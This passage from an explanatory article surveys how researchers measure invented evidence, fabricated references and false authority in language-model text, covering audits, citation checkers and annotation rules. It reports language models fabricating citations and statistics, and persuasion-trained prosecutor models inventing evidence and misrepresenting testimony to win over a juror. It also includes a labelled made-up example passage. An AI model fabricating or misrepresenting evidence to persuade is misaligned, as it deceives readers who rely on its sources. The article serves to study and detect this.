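# Measuring invented evidence and false authority in persuasive text written by language models

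## What is being measured

Invented evidence is evidence that a text presents as real but that has no source outside the text, such as a study that nobody ran or a percentage that nobody measured. False authority is an appeal to an expert or official body that does not exist, did not say what the text attributes to it, or has no expertise in the matter. Both are old faults in persuasive writing, but researchers have begun to count them because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent persuasive text on request that cites studies, figures and experts, some of which do not exist.

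The damage is easiest to see where readers depend on citations. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), on academic writing, describes citations as verifiable links in a chain of progress and mentions a legal brief, drafted with a language model's help, that cited judicial opinions from nonexistent cases. A court can look up those opinions, but someone reading an argument about school policy on a phone probably won't check its sources.

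### The annotator's task

To measure how often persuasive texts contain invented evidence or false authority, researchers ask annotators, who may be people or other language models, to label each text. In the simplest version, the annotator marks whether each one is present. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 14 yes-or-no labels, including false statements, appeals to authority and flattery. They applied these to 3,563 conversations in which a persuader, usually a language model, argued for one answer to a quiz question. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and a language model then labelled the whole collection.

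The passage below is a made-up example, so it is not evidence about school weeks. The authors and journal in item B are also made up.

> *Constructed passage.* Our district should move to a four-day school week. The academic case is strong. (A) A 2021 study in Oregon found that test scores rose 23%. Pupils are calmer too, according to (B) Harrowgate, L. M., and Szendrei-Cole, P. (2022), "Shorter Weeks, Steadier Pupils", *Journal of School Calendar Research*, 14(3), 201–219. Families have noticed, and (C) 78% of parents agree that the change is worth making. (D) A Nobel laureate in physics has called the four-day week the most sensible school reform in a generation. (E) Experts agree, and the board should act before the autumn.

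The five items differ greatly in how much an annotator can look up. Item B has authors, a title, a journal and page numbers. Item A has a year and a state but no author, and item E has nothing she can look up.

How an annotator labels a passage depends on the codebook, the written definitions, tests and examples that annotators follow. Its wording matters more than the label's name. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites work by Halterman and Keith on political concepts such as protest, in which giving a language model the full codebook text, rather than just the label's name, materially changed the validity of its labels. Two codebooks can also use similar names for different things. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark of passages in news articles that may trigger a reader's biases. Of the 12 articles labeled Authority Bias in *BAIT*, only 3 also carried the label Appeal to Authority from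 an older scheme, because *BAIT* requires a credential that takes the place of evidence, while the older label covers any appeal to a source.

Jones and colleagues used a broad authority tag, which covers appeals to experts, research or institutions, whether or not the appeal is sound. One of the examples in the tagging instructions is "pilots confirm". The same instructions later give a longer version, "pilots confirm this view frequently", as an example of a made-up fact. Their finding that 6% of conversations contained an appeal to authority therefore doesn't show how many of the authorities were false.

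The annotator also needs to know the unit of annotation, the piece of text that receives one label. The passage above gets one yes-or-no label for invented evidence if the unit is the whole text, and five if the unit is the item. Labelling whole texts can hide a trend that labelling items would reveal. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded them for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. After training against a sceptical juror, nearly every case contained at least one fabricated claim, so the share of cases labelled yes could hardly rise further. The number of fabricated claims per case had meanwhile risen from about one to more than six.

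### Truth, existence and support

When people call a piece of evidence fake, they tend to conflate three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the cited source exists, and whether the source supports the claim. Most checks of persuasive text written by language models have focused on whether claims are true. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) scored factual claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Such scores don't measure whether a cited source exists or supports the claim.

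Whether a source supports a claim only comes into question if the source exists. If it exists but does not contain what the text attributes to it, it is a misrepresented source. Wei and colleagues distinguish misrepresentation from fabrication, and one of their trials has both. The defendants were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The model prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", although the court records end in 1913. Neither is in the evidence that the researchers supplied, and they count both as fabricated. The model also said that the bag was in a room that only one defendant could enter. The evidence did include testimony about the room and the bag, but according to that testimony the key was on the outside of the door and another person had carried the bag. An annotator who checked only whether the testimony existed would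 have missed this misrepresentation.

A source can also exist and support a claim but be wrong. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a sales exercise in which a language model played the seller of a used car. A scripted buyer asked it five factual questions, and a fixed rule compared each answer with a record of the car's true condition. The record gave the mileage as 150,000 km and noted that the sales listing gave it as 90,000 km. The model answered 90,000, and the rule scored the answer as false. If the model had cited the listing, an annotator would have found a real source that gave that figure.

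A statistic can be true even if the model invented it, and false even if it came from a real source. Suppose that 60% of the parents in a town drive their children to school. A model writing a persuasive text could make up a percentage that happens to be 60%, or repeat a wrong one from a real source.

| | The number is right | The number is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The number comes from a source** | A town survey found 60%, and the text reports 60%. | A survey taken on a rainy morning found 85%, and the text reports 85%. |
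| **The number comes from no source** | The text says that a survey found 60%. There was no survey. | The text says that a survey found 85%. There was no survey. |

The text that reports the rainy-morning survey contains no invented evidence; the fault is in the survey. The text that claims 60% without a survey contains an invented statistic, which is a number presented as a finding that comes from no source. Even though the number is right, the text misleads the reader into believing that somebody measured it.

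Invented statistics need not be rare among figures that turn out to be roughly right. If a writer picks a whole percentage at random from 50 to 90 and the true value is 60, a checker who allows an error of two points will accept five of the 41 possible picks, or about 12%. A language model probably does better than random picking, because its guesses follow the pattern of figures in the text it learned from. A fact-checker who asks only whether numbers are roughly right will therefore miss some invented statistics. The same check will also flag some honest citations of inaccurate surveys.

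Some studies merge these questions on purpose. The false-statements tag in Jones and colleagues' scheme covers fabricated claims, false claims, faulty reasoning and faulty arithmetic. That suits their material, since every quiz question had a known answer and they wanted to see how misleading the persuaders were. They found false statements in 51% of conversations, but this is not a rate of invented evidence. In their last experiment, language models that had the correct answer to defend still made a false statement in 23 conversations, and 11 of those were about a single question, which asked people to compare the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of an Earth scaled down to the same size. The model repeatedly made a scaling error that didn't involve any source, giving the scaled height of Mount Everest as about 0.15 mm instead of around 0.04 mm.

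### Whether "fabricated" implies intent

In ordinary English, a person who fabricates evidence knows that it is false. Some researchers apply a similar standard to language models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which a model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Others define deception without referring to the model's mental state. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as a misrepresentation of truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It classifies fake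 citations as fabrication, and distinguishes a plain behavioural form of fabrication from a strategic form that serves a goal.

Wei and colleagues tested whether their models' fabrications were deception, where a model recognises that a claim has no support and states it anyway, or hallucination, where it fails to notice that the evidence is missing. They collected fabricated claims that the models had made at three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Sometimes they asked outside the trial and supplied the list of evidence. Sometimes they returned the model to the point in the trial just before it had made the claim, and had the judge interrupt with a question that it had to answer truthfully. The models accepted some of the fabricated claims as true, more often inside the trial than outside it, and more often the longer they had trained.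 Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination.

Such questioning may show little about what the model believed when it wrote the text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This fits the gap between the two ways of asking well. A model can accept a claim in one setting and reject it in the other, and neither answer is obviously the real one.

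One could instead infer intent from the situation. *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long working relationships between language models, tells its auditor to record deception only where there is a plausible intent to mislead for advantage. Because the simulated events put the model under pressure and give it something to gain by deceiving, any departure from the truth connected with that pressure counts as strategic. In persuasive text, this rule would not distinguish one invented study from another. The model has been told to win every argument it writes, and every invented study helps it do so, so all of them would pass the test for intent.

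A middle possibility is speech that is indifferent to whether it is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. *AI Deception* (2025), whose framework relies on observable outcomes rather than mental states, concedes that some output of this kind may meet its criteria for deception. Indifference may best describe a model that puts citation-like text where a citation belongs. But an annotator cannot identify either indifference or lying from the text alone, so for annotation "invented" means only that the evidence has no origin, regardless of what the writer knew. "Fabricated" is best reserved for studies that use it as an annotation code.

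### Definitions by process and by product

Leaving intent aside, we can define invented evidence by process, as evidence the model had no source for, or by product, as evidence for which no source can be found. Published definitions of hallucination include both kinds. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects many definitions, including one from health research that refers to topics on which the model has not had adequate training or supervision, which concerns process. Another, from academia, refers to made-up information with untraceable references. This concerns the product, since a reader can at least try to trace a reference.

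The process and product definitions give different answers in two situations. A model may guess at an author and a title, and a matching paper may happen to exist. Only the process definition counts that reference as invented. A model may also correctly repeat a figure from a web page that has since disappeared, which only the product definition counts as invented. An annotator who sees only the text cannot tell a guess from a memory, because the words are the same. To apply the process definition, she would need the model's training data, a log of any searches it ran, or some way to read its internal state. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute, as the Old Bailey experiment showed, so she can apply only the product definition.

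Whether a claim counts as fabricated depends on where annotators look for a source. They check it against a reference record, which is a fixed body of information. Wei and colleagues use the numbered list of evidence in each case. They chose the Old Bailey trials because the trials provide this closed record, whereas in open-ended persuasion a model may bring in any fact, which makes it hard to tell a grounded claim from a fabricated one. The closed record makes the labels clean but the concept of fabrication slightly odd, because a true detail that a model prosecutor mentioned would count as fabricated if it was in the newspapers of the day but not on the list.

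No such list exists for the argument about the school week. An annotator has to search bibliographic indexes, survey archives and the open web, and if she finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly she searched. A claim is unverifiable, rather than false, if she can neither confirm nor contradict it after a search whose extent she has stated.

Researchers judge annotators against ground truth, the correct label for each item, which must be established independently of the annotators being tested. Often they use labels that people agree on. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two researchers coded 75 product descriptions for persuasive strategies, and the labels they agreed on became the standard for scoring language models' labels. Careful readers are probably the best judges of a strategy such as positive amplification, but two careful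 readers can agree that a reference is genuine and both be wrong. Ground truth about a reference has to come from a search, or from whoever planted it.

Prevalence is the share of units that truly have the feature. The share that annotators mark "yes" is an estimate of it, because they miss some cases and wrongly flag others. Prevalence also depends on which texts are measured. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues tagged, language models made false statements 94% of the time when defending a false answer and 7% when defending a true one, so the overall figure of 51% depends heavily on how often the experimenters assigned a false answer.

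## When a cited source counts as invented

An invented source is a cited work, document or person that does not exist. A full reference, like item B in the school-week passage, includes a title, authors, a year, a journal or conference, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for a published work. A language model can get some of these details right and others wrong. Studies differ in how many details must be wrong for a reference to count as invented, so the same reference can count as invented in one study but not in another.

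### Checking a reference field by field

To check a reference, the annotator splits it into its details, or fields, and searches for the title. She then compares the other fields with the search results and chooses a label.

People can easily split a reference into its fields, but programs often get it wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, an automatic citation checker, and compares ways of reading references from PDF files. A parser with fixed rules read the author field correctly 85.6% of the time, and a language model that reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. A reading error can make a genuine title impossible to find, so an annotator whose search fails should first check the wording she searched for against the original text.

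The title is the best field to search for, because few works share one. Authors' names are a poor guide, because an annotator who looks one up may find a real and prolific researcher even if the cited paper does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Where the apparently invented references named real researchers, those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references.

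A single failed search is also weak evidence that a reference is invented. Zhao and colleagues first searched an index built from two large databases and failed to find 4.9% of references. They then removed items that were unlikely to be academic works, which left 2.33%, and extracted the titles again more carefully, which left 1.54%. They then looked up the remainder on Google Scholar. More than two-thirds of the first failures were therefore either items outside the scope of the audit or badly extracted titles.

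If the search finds the title, the annotator compares the remaining fields but must allow for different versions of the paper. The same paper may appear as a preprint, in conference proceedings and in a journal, with a different year and venue each time. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 44.8% of the sampled quantum computing papers had both a preprint and a published version, compared with 0.4% of the medical papers. They therefore accept a match with any citable version.

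Their results also show why an annotator shouldn't require a perfect match. They gave three language models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full bibliographic records. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were entirely correct. An annotator who counted every flawed reference as invented would have rejected about half of these records, even though the papers all exist.

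The annotator has to open each identifier, such as a DOI, and compare the title of the paper it leads to with the title in the reference, because a working DOI shows only that some paper has that code.

### Ansari's five types of failure

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff had checked each reference the software flagged. Ansari assigned each of the 100 a main type based on the fault a person checking it would notice most easily.

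| Type | Share | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | The reference matches no real work | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", which is not in the journal volume given |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real and made-up details are mixed | Nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier leads to a different work | A valid preprint number for a paper with another title and other authors |
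| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | The model left a template unfilled | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A title that suits the field belongs to no real work | A title on reverse-engineering the model GPT-2, credited to "Nanda, N." |

The types overlap. Semantic hallucination is the main type for only one reference but the secondary type for 63, because nearly every invented title sounds right for its field. The coding procedure gave every reference a secondary type, which made it almost inevitable that all 100 would combine more than one kind of failure, a finding Ansari emphasizes. Ansari coded the references alone, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

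An annotator can still use the distinction between total fabrication and partial corruption, because some of the partly corrupted references lead to real papers. One of them cites *MuSR*, a paper on testing how language models reason. The reference leaves out two authors, adds someone who was not an author and names the wrong conference, but anyone who searches for the title will find the paper. The engineers' reference, by contrast, names real authors who published a paper in the same year, but no work has the title it gives.

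Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 papers that contained these references. Ansari concludes that reviewers do not routinely check citations. The two placeholder cases are the best evidence for this, since anybody who read "Firstname Lastname" would have noticed it. The reviewers probably missed the invented references because they didn't look at them, rather than because the forgeries were convincing. The figures don't show how often reviewers miss invented references, because all 100 references come from accepted papers and nobody counted the ones that reviewers caught elsewhere.

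Journals seem to catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

### CiteTracer's three classes

Many citation checkers classify each reference as either real or fake. CiteTracer adds a third class for references where the evidence is inconclusive, and divides the three classes into twelve codes.

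| Class | Codes |
|---|---|
| REAL | R1: exact match. R2: a difference of format, such as an abbreviated journal name. R3: an author list shortened with "et al." |
| POTENTIAL | P1: a variant of an author's name, such as Kate for Katherine. P2: a non-academic source, such as a blog post. P3: a minor detail, such as page numbers, that no database confirms or contradicts |
| HALLUCINATED | H1: wrong title. H2: wrong authors. H3: wrong journal or conference. H4: wrong year. H5: wrong identifier. H6: a minor detail that a database contradicts |

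The label HALLUCINATED covers much more than invented sources. For example, a reference to a real paper with the year off by one gets the HALLUCINATED code H4. The line between the POTENTIAL code P3 and the HALLUCINATED code H6 depends on what databases record, so a made-up page range can count as POTENTIAL for one paper and HALLUCINATED for another. Li and colleagues say that this distinction concerns the available evidence, which makes it a definition by product.

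The program first extracts the reference's fields, using a language model to compare the text with an image of the page. It then looks for evidence, starting with the places that take the least work to search: a store of references it has already verified, then any link in the reference, then eight academic databases at once, and finally the open web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports REAL, which may take only one lookup, and returns HALLUCINATED only after completing the whole search.

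At each stage, fixed rules compare the fields, allowing for differences such as capitalisation and known abbreviations. A language model examines the mismatches that the rules can't explain and passes the case to one of three judges, also language models, that each specialise in one class. When Li and colleagues replaced the three judges with one general judge, F1 for the middle class, POTENTIAL, fell from 95.8 to 20.8. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a class that a checker finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

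For the main test, Li and colleagues built a set of 2,450 references by taking real ones and altering most of them to fit the codes. CiteTracer classified 97.55% of them correctly, with F1 scores of 97.0 for REAL, 95.8 for POTENTIAL and 98.5 for HALLUCINATED. It accepted only 2 of the 1,156 HALLUCINATED references as real. It made the opposite error more often, labeling 34 of 1,023 genuine references HALLUCINATED, or 69 of 1,015 when it had to read them from a PDF.

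CiteTracer was also tested on 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had identified as fabricated when rejecting submissions. It labelled 929 of them HALLUCINATED, or 97.1%, and the other 28 POTENTIAL. This shows that CiteTracer rarely misses the kind of fabrication that organisers catch. But the set contains no genuine references, so a program that labelled everything HALLUCINATED would have scored 100% on it. The only evidence about false accusations comes from the constructed references.

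### One reference, several labels

Suppose two fictional researchers, Adeyemi and Holt, published an article called "Late Buses and Early Bells" in 2019. A persuasive text cites the right title, journal and year but names Marchetti and Quist as the authors.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses a scoring rule that makes the effect of such an error easy to calculate. Each reference gets a score from 0 to 100:

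score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three terms runs from 0 to 1. Naser calls a score of 80 or more a confirmed match and a score from 65 to 79 a probable match, and treats anything lower as hallucinated. The bus article gets 60 for its title, nothing for its authors and 20 for its year. Its total of 80 makes it a confirmed match, even though both authors are wrong. If the year were also wrong, the score would be 60 and the reference would count as hallucinated.

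| Rule | Label for the bus article |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: does the title exist? | Matched, so not counted |
| Naser: is the weighted score at least 80? | Confirmed |
| Li and colleagues: does every field agree? | HALLUCINATED, code H2 |
| Ansari: what is the most noticeable fault? | Partial attribute corruption, a type of hallucinated citation |
| Does the cited work exist? | Real source with wrong authors |

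The annotator should use the last row for invented sources. A reader who searches for the title will find the article and can judge whether it supports the argument, which would be impossible if the article didn't exist. The annotator should record the wrong author names separately. They matter more if the text relies on who the authors are, but the fault is then false authority.

A source also counts as real if its title contains a small error but the reference still leads to one particular work. If the title is completely different, as in the engineers' reference, the source counts as invented even though its authors are real.

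### How rates vary by model and prompt

The choice of threshold can change a published hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. Naser asked ten language models from seven developers for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. When Naser counted every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, the rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Accepting probable matches as well lowered Haiku's rate to 22.8%, and the highest rate was then 23.8%, for Kimi K2.5. Across all ten models, accepting them lowered the rate from about 42% to about 17%.

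The lower figures are probably closer to the share of invented sources. Naser had another language model search the web for a sample of references from each group, and it found that 71 of the 75 probable matches were real. So were 8 of the 75 lowest-scoring references, which means even the looser threshold rejects some real works. The models tested were small and mid-sized and had no web search. Larger models, or models with web search, may do better.

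The wording of the prompt also affected the hallucination rate. Under the strict threshold, the rate was 74.1% when prompts asked for recent work and 55.0% when they asked for the most important papers on a topic. Every model did worse with recent work. Naser suggests this is because well-known papers appear many times in the training data, while new ones appear rarely or not at all. Naser does not explain why both rates are well above the overall 42%, but a likely reason is that the overall figure includes prompts in which the models only had to pick papers from a supplied list.

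Neither Ansari's study nor Naser's shows which kind of error language models make most often, because they used differently screened samples. Ansari infers from the 66% that language models invent whole references by default. Naser concludes that they mostly distort real ones, because only 6.0% of the hallucinated references resembled no indexed work. But 58.3% of Naser's hallucinated references were the probable matches, most of which seem to be genuine, whereas GPTZero's staff had tried to remove genuine references before Ansari began.

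Naser's conclusion that the request to cite causes the fabrication needs more caution. Naser stresses that no model gave a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for references, but the instructions in this condition told the models not to cite specific papers. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, not what a model will do when a prompt asks it to win an argument and doesn't mention sources.

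### Two audits of published papers

Two large audits have looked for invented references in posted or published papers. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references. A reference had to be absent from four databases to be flagged. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone across the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central.

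| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| Test | Absent from four databases | Title not found in two databases or on Google Scholar |
| What they count | Individual references | Unmatched references above the level before language models |
| Total | 4,046 | 146,932 for 2025 |
| Per 10,000 references | 0.4 over the whole set | 27 in PubMed Central in August 2025 |

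Zhao and colleagues' total is 36 times Topaz and colleagues', although the audits examined similar numbers of references. Zhao and colleagues added up four collections, but that doesn't explain the difference. For just one of them, PubMed Central, they estimated 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, scaled up from a sample of a tenth of its papers. That is twice Topaz and colleagues' total.

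The mix of journals and dates could explain some of the gap. Zhao and colleagues found fewer invented references in the most influential tenth of journals. But the rate stayed between 0.11% and 0.24% across the broad middle of journals, and even 0.11% of 97.1 million references would be about 107,000. Older papers would also lower the rate, since language models wrote none of them. But nearly all of the references would have to come from before the rise to bring the rate down from 27 per 10,000 to 0.4.

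The definitions are also close, since both audits check whether a work can be found, not whether every field is right. The difference therefore probably comes mostly from the method of estimation. Topaz and colleagues flag particular references, which requires a strict test because even a low rate of false alarms would produce more false flags than correct ones. CiteTracer wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine references in its main test, roughly 12 times the rate of invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central.

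Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating how many references are invented overall, without deciding whether any single one is. Suppose that before language models came into use, 50 of every 10,000 references failed to match a database record because of typing errors and gaps in the databases, and that 77 fail now. The method would estimate that 27 in 10,000 are invented, although nobody can say which 27 of the 77 they are. Because it keeps doubtful cases, it can count far more invented references than a strict rule for flagging individual ones.

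Its weakness is that anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as invention. For example, databases take time to add new works, so the newest references may be the hardest to find even when they are real. Zhao and colleagues have evidence that language models cause much of the excess. Within arXiv, the excess is higher in fields where more abstracts show signs of being written by a language model, with a correlation of 0.44. They also regard their figure as a lower bound, because their matching is lenient and they test only titles. The total for 2025 is partly a projection, since it assumes that the trends up to August continued to December.

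A reader also needs to know whether a rate counts papers or references. GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Per 10,000 papers, that is about 109 affected papers but 207 invented references, because one paper had 13 and others had several. In PubMed Central, papers average about 51 references, so a rate of 27 per 10,000 references means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. This doesn't mean that 14% of papers are affected, since one paper can contain several invented references.

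Both audits depend on databases that invented references can enter. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only in other papers' reference lists, and their rule accepts a title if several papers cite it. Ansari traced one invented NeurIPS reference to an early version of another paper, which contained the same false entry. An annotator should therefore look for the work itself or its publisher's record, because citations in other papers are not enough to show that it exists.

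### Dead links and invented web addresses

Texts written by models with web search often cite web addresses instead of full references. An address that doesn't work may be invented, or it may have led to a real page that has since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If a page returns an error or fails to load, they look for an archived copy from any date. They call the address stale if they find a copy and hallucinated if they don't.

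In Rao and colleagues' test of ten models and research agents, between 5% and 18% of the cited web addresses didn't work, and between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent failed, but most of these had once been real pages. GPT-4.1 had a lower failure rate, 5.4%, but none of its dead addresses had ever been archived. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was making addresses up instead of copying them from search results, though the sample for GPT-4.1 had only 336 addresses.

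The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a page that existed but was never archived will wrongly count as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they leave out sites that block automated visitors, but this error pushes the rates up. Annotators can also mistake a blocked page for a dead one. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.

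An invented URL doesn't prove that the source is invented, because a model may name a real report correctly but guess its URL. If the text gives a title or an author, the annotator should search for those before deciding, and record the bad URL as a separate fault. If the text gives only a URL, and the link is dead with no archived copy, the annotator should treat the source as unverifiable unless the site's owner can confirm that the page never existed.

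### Citations with no title to search for

Item B has a title, so the annotator can run the whole check on it. She finds no article called "Shorter Weeks, Steadier Pupils" and no *Journal of School Calendar Research*. The missing journal is stronger evidence than the missing article, because a journal in its fourteenth volume should have earlier volumes on record. She also finds nothing similar by anyone called Harrowgate or Szendrei-Cole. Item B is therefore an invented source, and would count as a total fabrication in Ansari's scheme and as HALLUCINATED in CiteTracer's.

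Zhao and colleagues point out that scholarly references are among the simplest things to verify, because they are separate items that can be looked up in databases, while claims in policy memos have no comparable index. Most citations in persuasive text are harder to check. A speech to a school board is more likely to mention a district report, a parents' survey or a news story than a scholarly paper. Zhao and colleagues exclude non-academic sources from their audit, and CiteTracer automatically labels them POTENTIAL. A rate of invented citations measured on scholarly reference lists therefore leaves out much of what persuasive writers cite.

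Their estimation method is also hard to apply to persuasive texts that a model writes for an experiment. It needs a large body of similar writing from before language models to show how often ordinary citations fail to match, and no such body exists for these texts.

The greatest difficulty is that many citations consist only of a phrase such as "a 2021 study". No search can show that this study doesn't exist, because thousands of studies appeared in 2021 and the phrase fits all of them. A citation is underspecified if its details could fit more than one work. None of the studies above offers a rule for such cases, but the following one is consistent with the definition of an invented source:

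1. Search with every detail that the text gives, including the place, the topic and the reported finding.
2. If exactly one work fits all of them, treat it as the cited source and continue with the ordinary check.
3. If no work fits, or several do, label the source unverifiable and note that the citation is underspecified. Don't label it invented.
4. Make an exception if the details point to a complete list that the annotator can consult. If a text cites a district's annual report for 2021, and the district's full list of reports has none for that year, the source is invented.

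The annotator should not assume that a citation refers to the closest real study she can find. Suppose she finds a 2021 study of Oregon schools in which test scores rose by 3%. She should not say that item A misrepresents this study, because nothing in the text shows that the writer meant it.

This rule favours vague writing. A model might give ten full references in its essays, four of them invented, while a later version gives one invented reference and nine mentions of "a recent study". The rate of invented sources would fall from 40% to 10%, even though readers could check fewer of the citations. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the number of underspecified citations alongside the number of invented ones. Counting every untraceable study as invented would mislabel a lot of honest writing, since newspaper columnists and politicians also say "a recent study" when they have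 a real one in mind.

Item A is underspecified under this rule. "A 2021 study in Oregon" gives a place and a year, but many studies could fit. If the search doesn't single one out, the annotator labels the source unverifiable. She still has to judge the 23% figure separately.

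## When a statistic or finding counts as invented

Item A in the school-week passage mentions a study and gives a number. The annotator could not identify the study, but she still has to judge the number. A statistic is invented if it does not come from any source, so she has to search for a source for the number.

### Tracing a number

Before searching for a statistic such as "23%", the annotator writes down what the number is supposed to measure, in which population, where, when and according to whom. Searching for the number alone doesn't help, because many unrelated documents contain it.

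| | Item A | Item C |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | A rise of 23% | 78% |
| Quantity | Test scores, with no subject or scale | Agreement that the change is worth making |
| Population | Pupils of unstated age | Parents |
| Place | Oregon | None |
| Date | 2021, for the study if not for the tests | None |
| Claimed source | "A 2021 study" | None |

She then looks for a source that gives the figure and fits the other details. The more blanks there are, the more likely a number is to match some document by coincidence. For a finding without a number, such as "pupils are calmer", she writes down the direction of the effect instead.

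The quantity needs the most care, because dropping a few words can change the unit. Education Next's *Switch to four-day school week slows learning* (2021), a press release about research on Oregon schools, reports that maths scores were down by 8.8% of a standard deviation four years after schools switched to a four-day week. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. On a test with an average score of 200 and a standard deviation of 15, a fall of 8.8% of a standard deviation is about 1.3 points, while a fall of 8.8% in the average score is 17.6 points. The claim "scores fell by 8.8%" has a real source and the right digits, but it would overstate the loss on this test by a factor of about 13.

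Some numbers come from the text's own arithmetic. If a text says that losing 3 hours a week adds up to 108 hours over a 36-week school year, the annotator traces the 3 hours and the 36 weeks and checks the multiplication. A wrong product would be an arithmetic error, not an invented statistic.

### The five outcomes

| Outcome | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Traced and accurate | A source gives the figure, within tolerance, for the same quantity, population, place and date | No fault |
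| Traced but altered | The text identifies a source, but that source gives a different figure or gives this one for something else | Misrepresented source |
| Contradicted | The search finds no origin, and good evidence on the same quantity rules the figure out | Contradicted |
| Untraced | The search finds neither an origin nor evidence against the figure | Unverifiable |
| Plainly hypothetical | The text offers the figure as a supposition | No fault |

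The difference between an altered and a contradicted number is whether the text identifies its source. If a text attributes 78% to a named survey and the survey's figure is 68%, the number is altered. If the text names no survey, the annotator can't tell whether the writer changed a figure, only that the evidence contradicts it.

A contradicted or untraced number isn't automatically an invented statistic. To call it invented, the annotator needs a complete record of the places it could have come from. She has one, or something close to it, in these cases:

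- The text credits the number to a source that does not exist, and a search finds the number nowhere else.
- The text credits the number to a real document that has no figure for that quantity, and a search finds the number nowhere else. The source is then also misrepresented.
- The number describes a case whose facts all come from a fixed file, as in the Old Bailey trials.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests language models as judges of research assistants, includes a made-up example of the second case. The researchers inserted two statistics into an assistant's reply to a question about tax rates. The first was that people with complex investment income are 35% more likely to make errors, "according to IRS Publication 525". An annotator can check this by reading that one document from the US tax authority. The second was that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their tax rate, according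 to "a recent study" by the Congressional Budget Office. Checking this would take longer, because the annotator would have to search everything the office has published recently. The benchmark classes both statistics as fabricated because neither is in the sources the assistant had retrieved.

A number is plainly hypothetical if an ordinary reader wouldn't think anyone had measured it. "Suppose a tenth of families save a day's fuel" qualifies, and so does a figure of speech such as "ninety-nine per cent of parents just want a quiet morning". But a later line in the same text such as "since a tenth of families will save fuel" presents the supposition as a finding, so the annotator has to trace it.

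### Rounding, rough figures and old figures

Writers round numbers, so the annotator needs a rule for how far a figure may differ from its source. One option is to set fixed margins, as *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) does when grading whether recomputed results match published ones. For ordinary figures, a result within 5% of the published number counts as reproduced, one between 5% and 10% away counts as close, and one further away counts as not reproduced.

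The margin can also depend on the wording. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a protocol that checks numbers in language models' answers against stored data. The protocol can require an exact match or a match after rounding, and it can allow a wider margin for numbers qualified by "about" or "approximately".

The second approach suits persuasive text better. A recomputed result can legitimately differ a little from the original, but a writer who copies a number has no reason to do more than round it. A wide margin also accepts more invented numbers. In the earlier example of a writer who picks a percentage at random, a 5% margin accepts seven of the 41 possible picks, or 17%, while rounding to the nearest whole number accepts only one, or 2%.

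The following rule combines the two:

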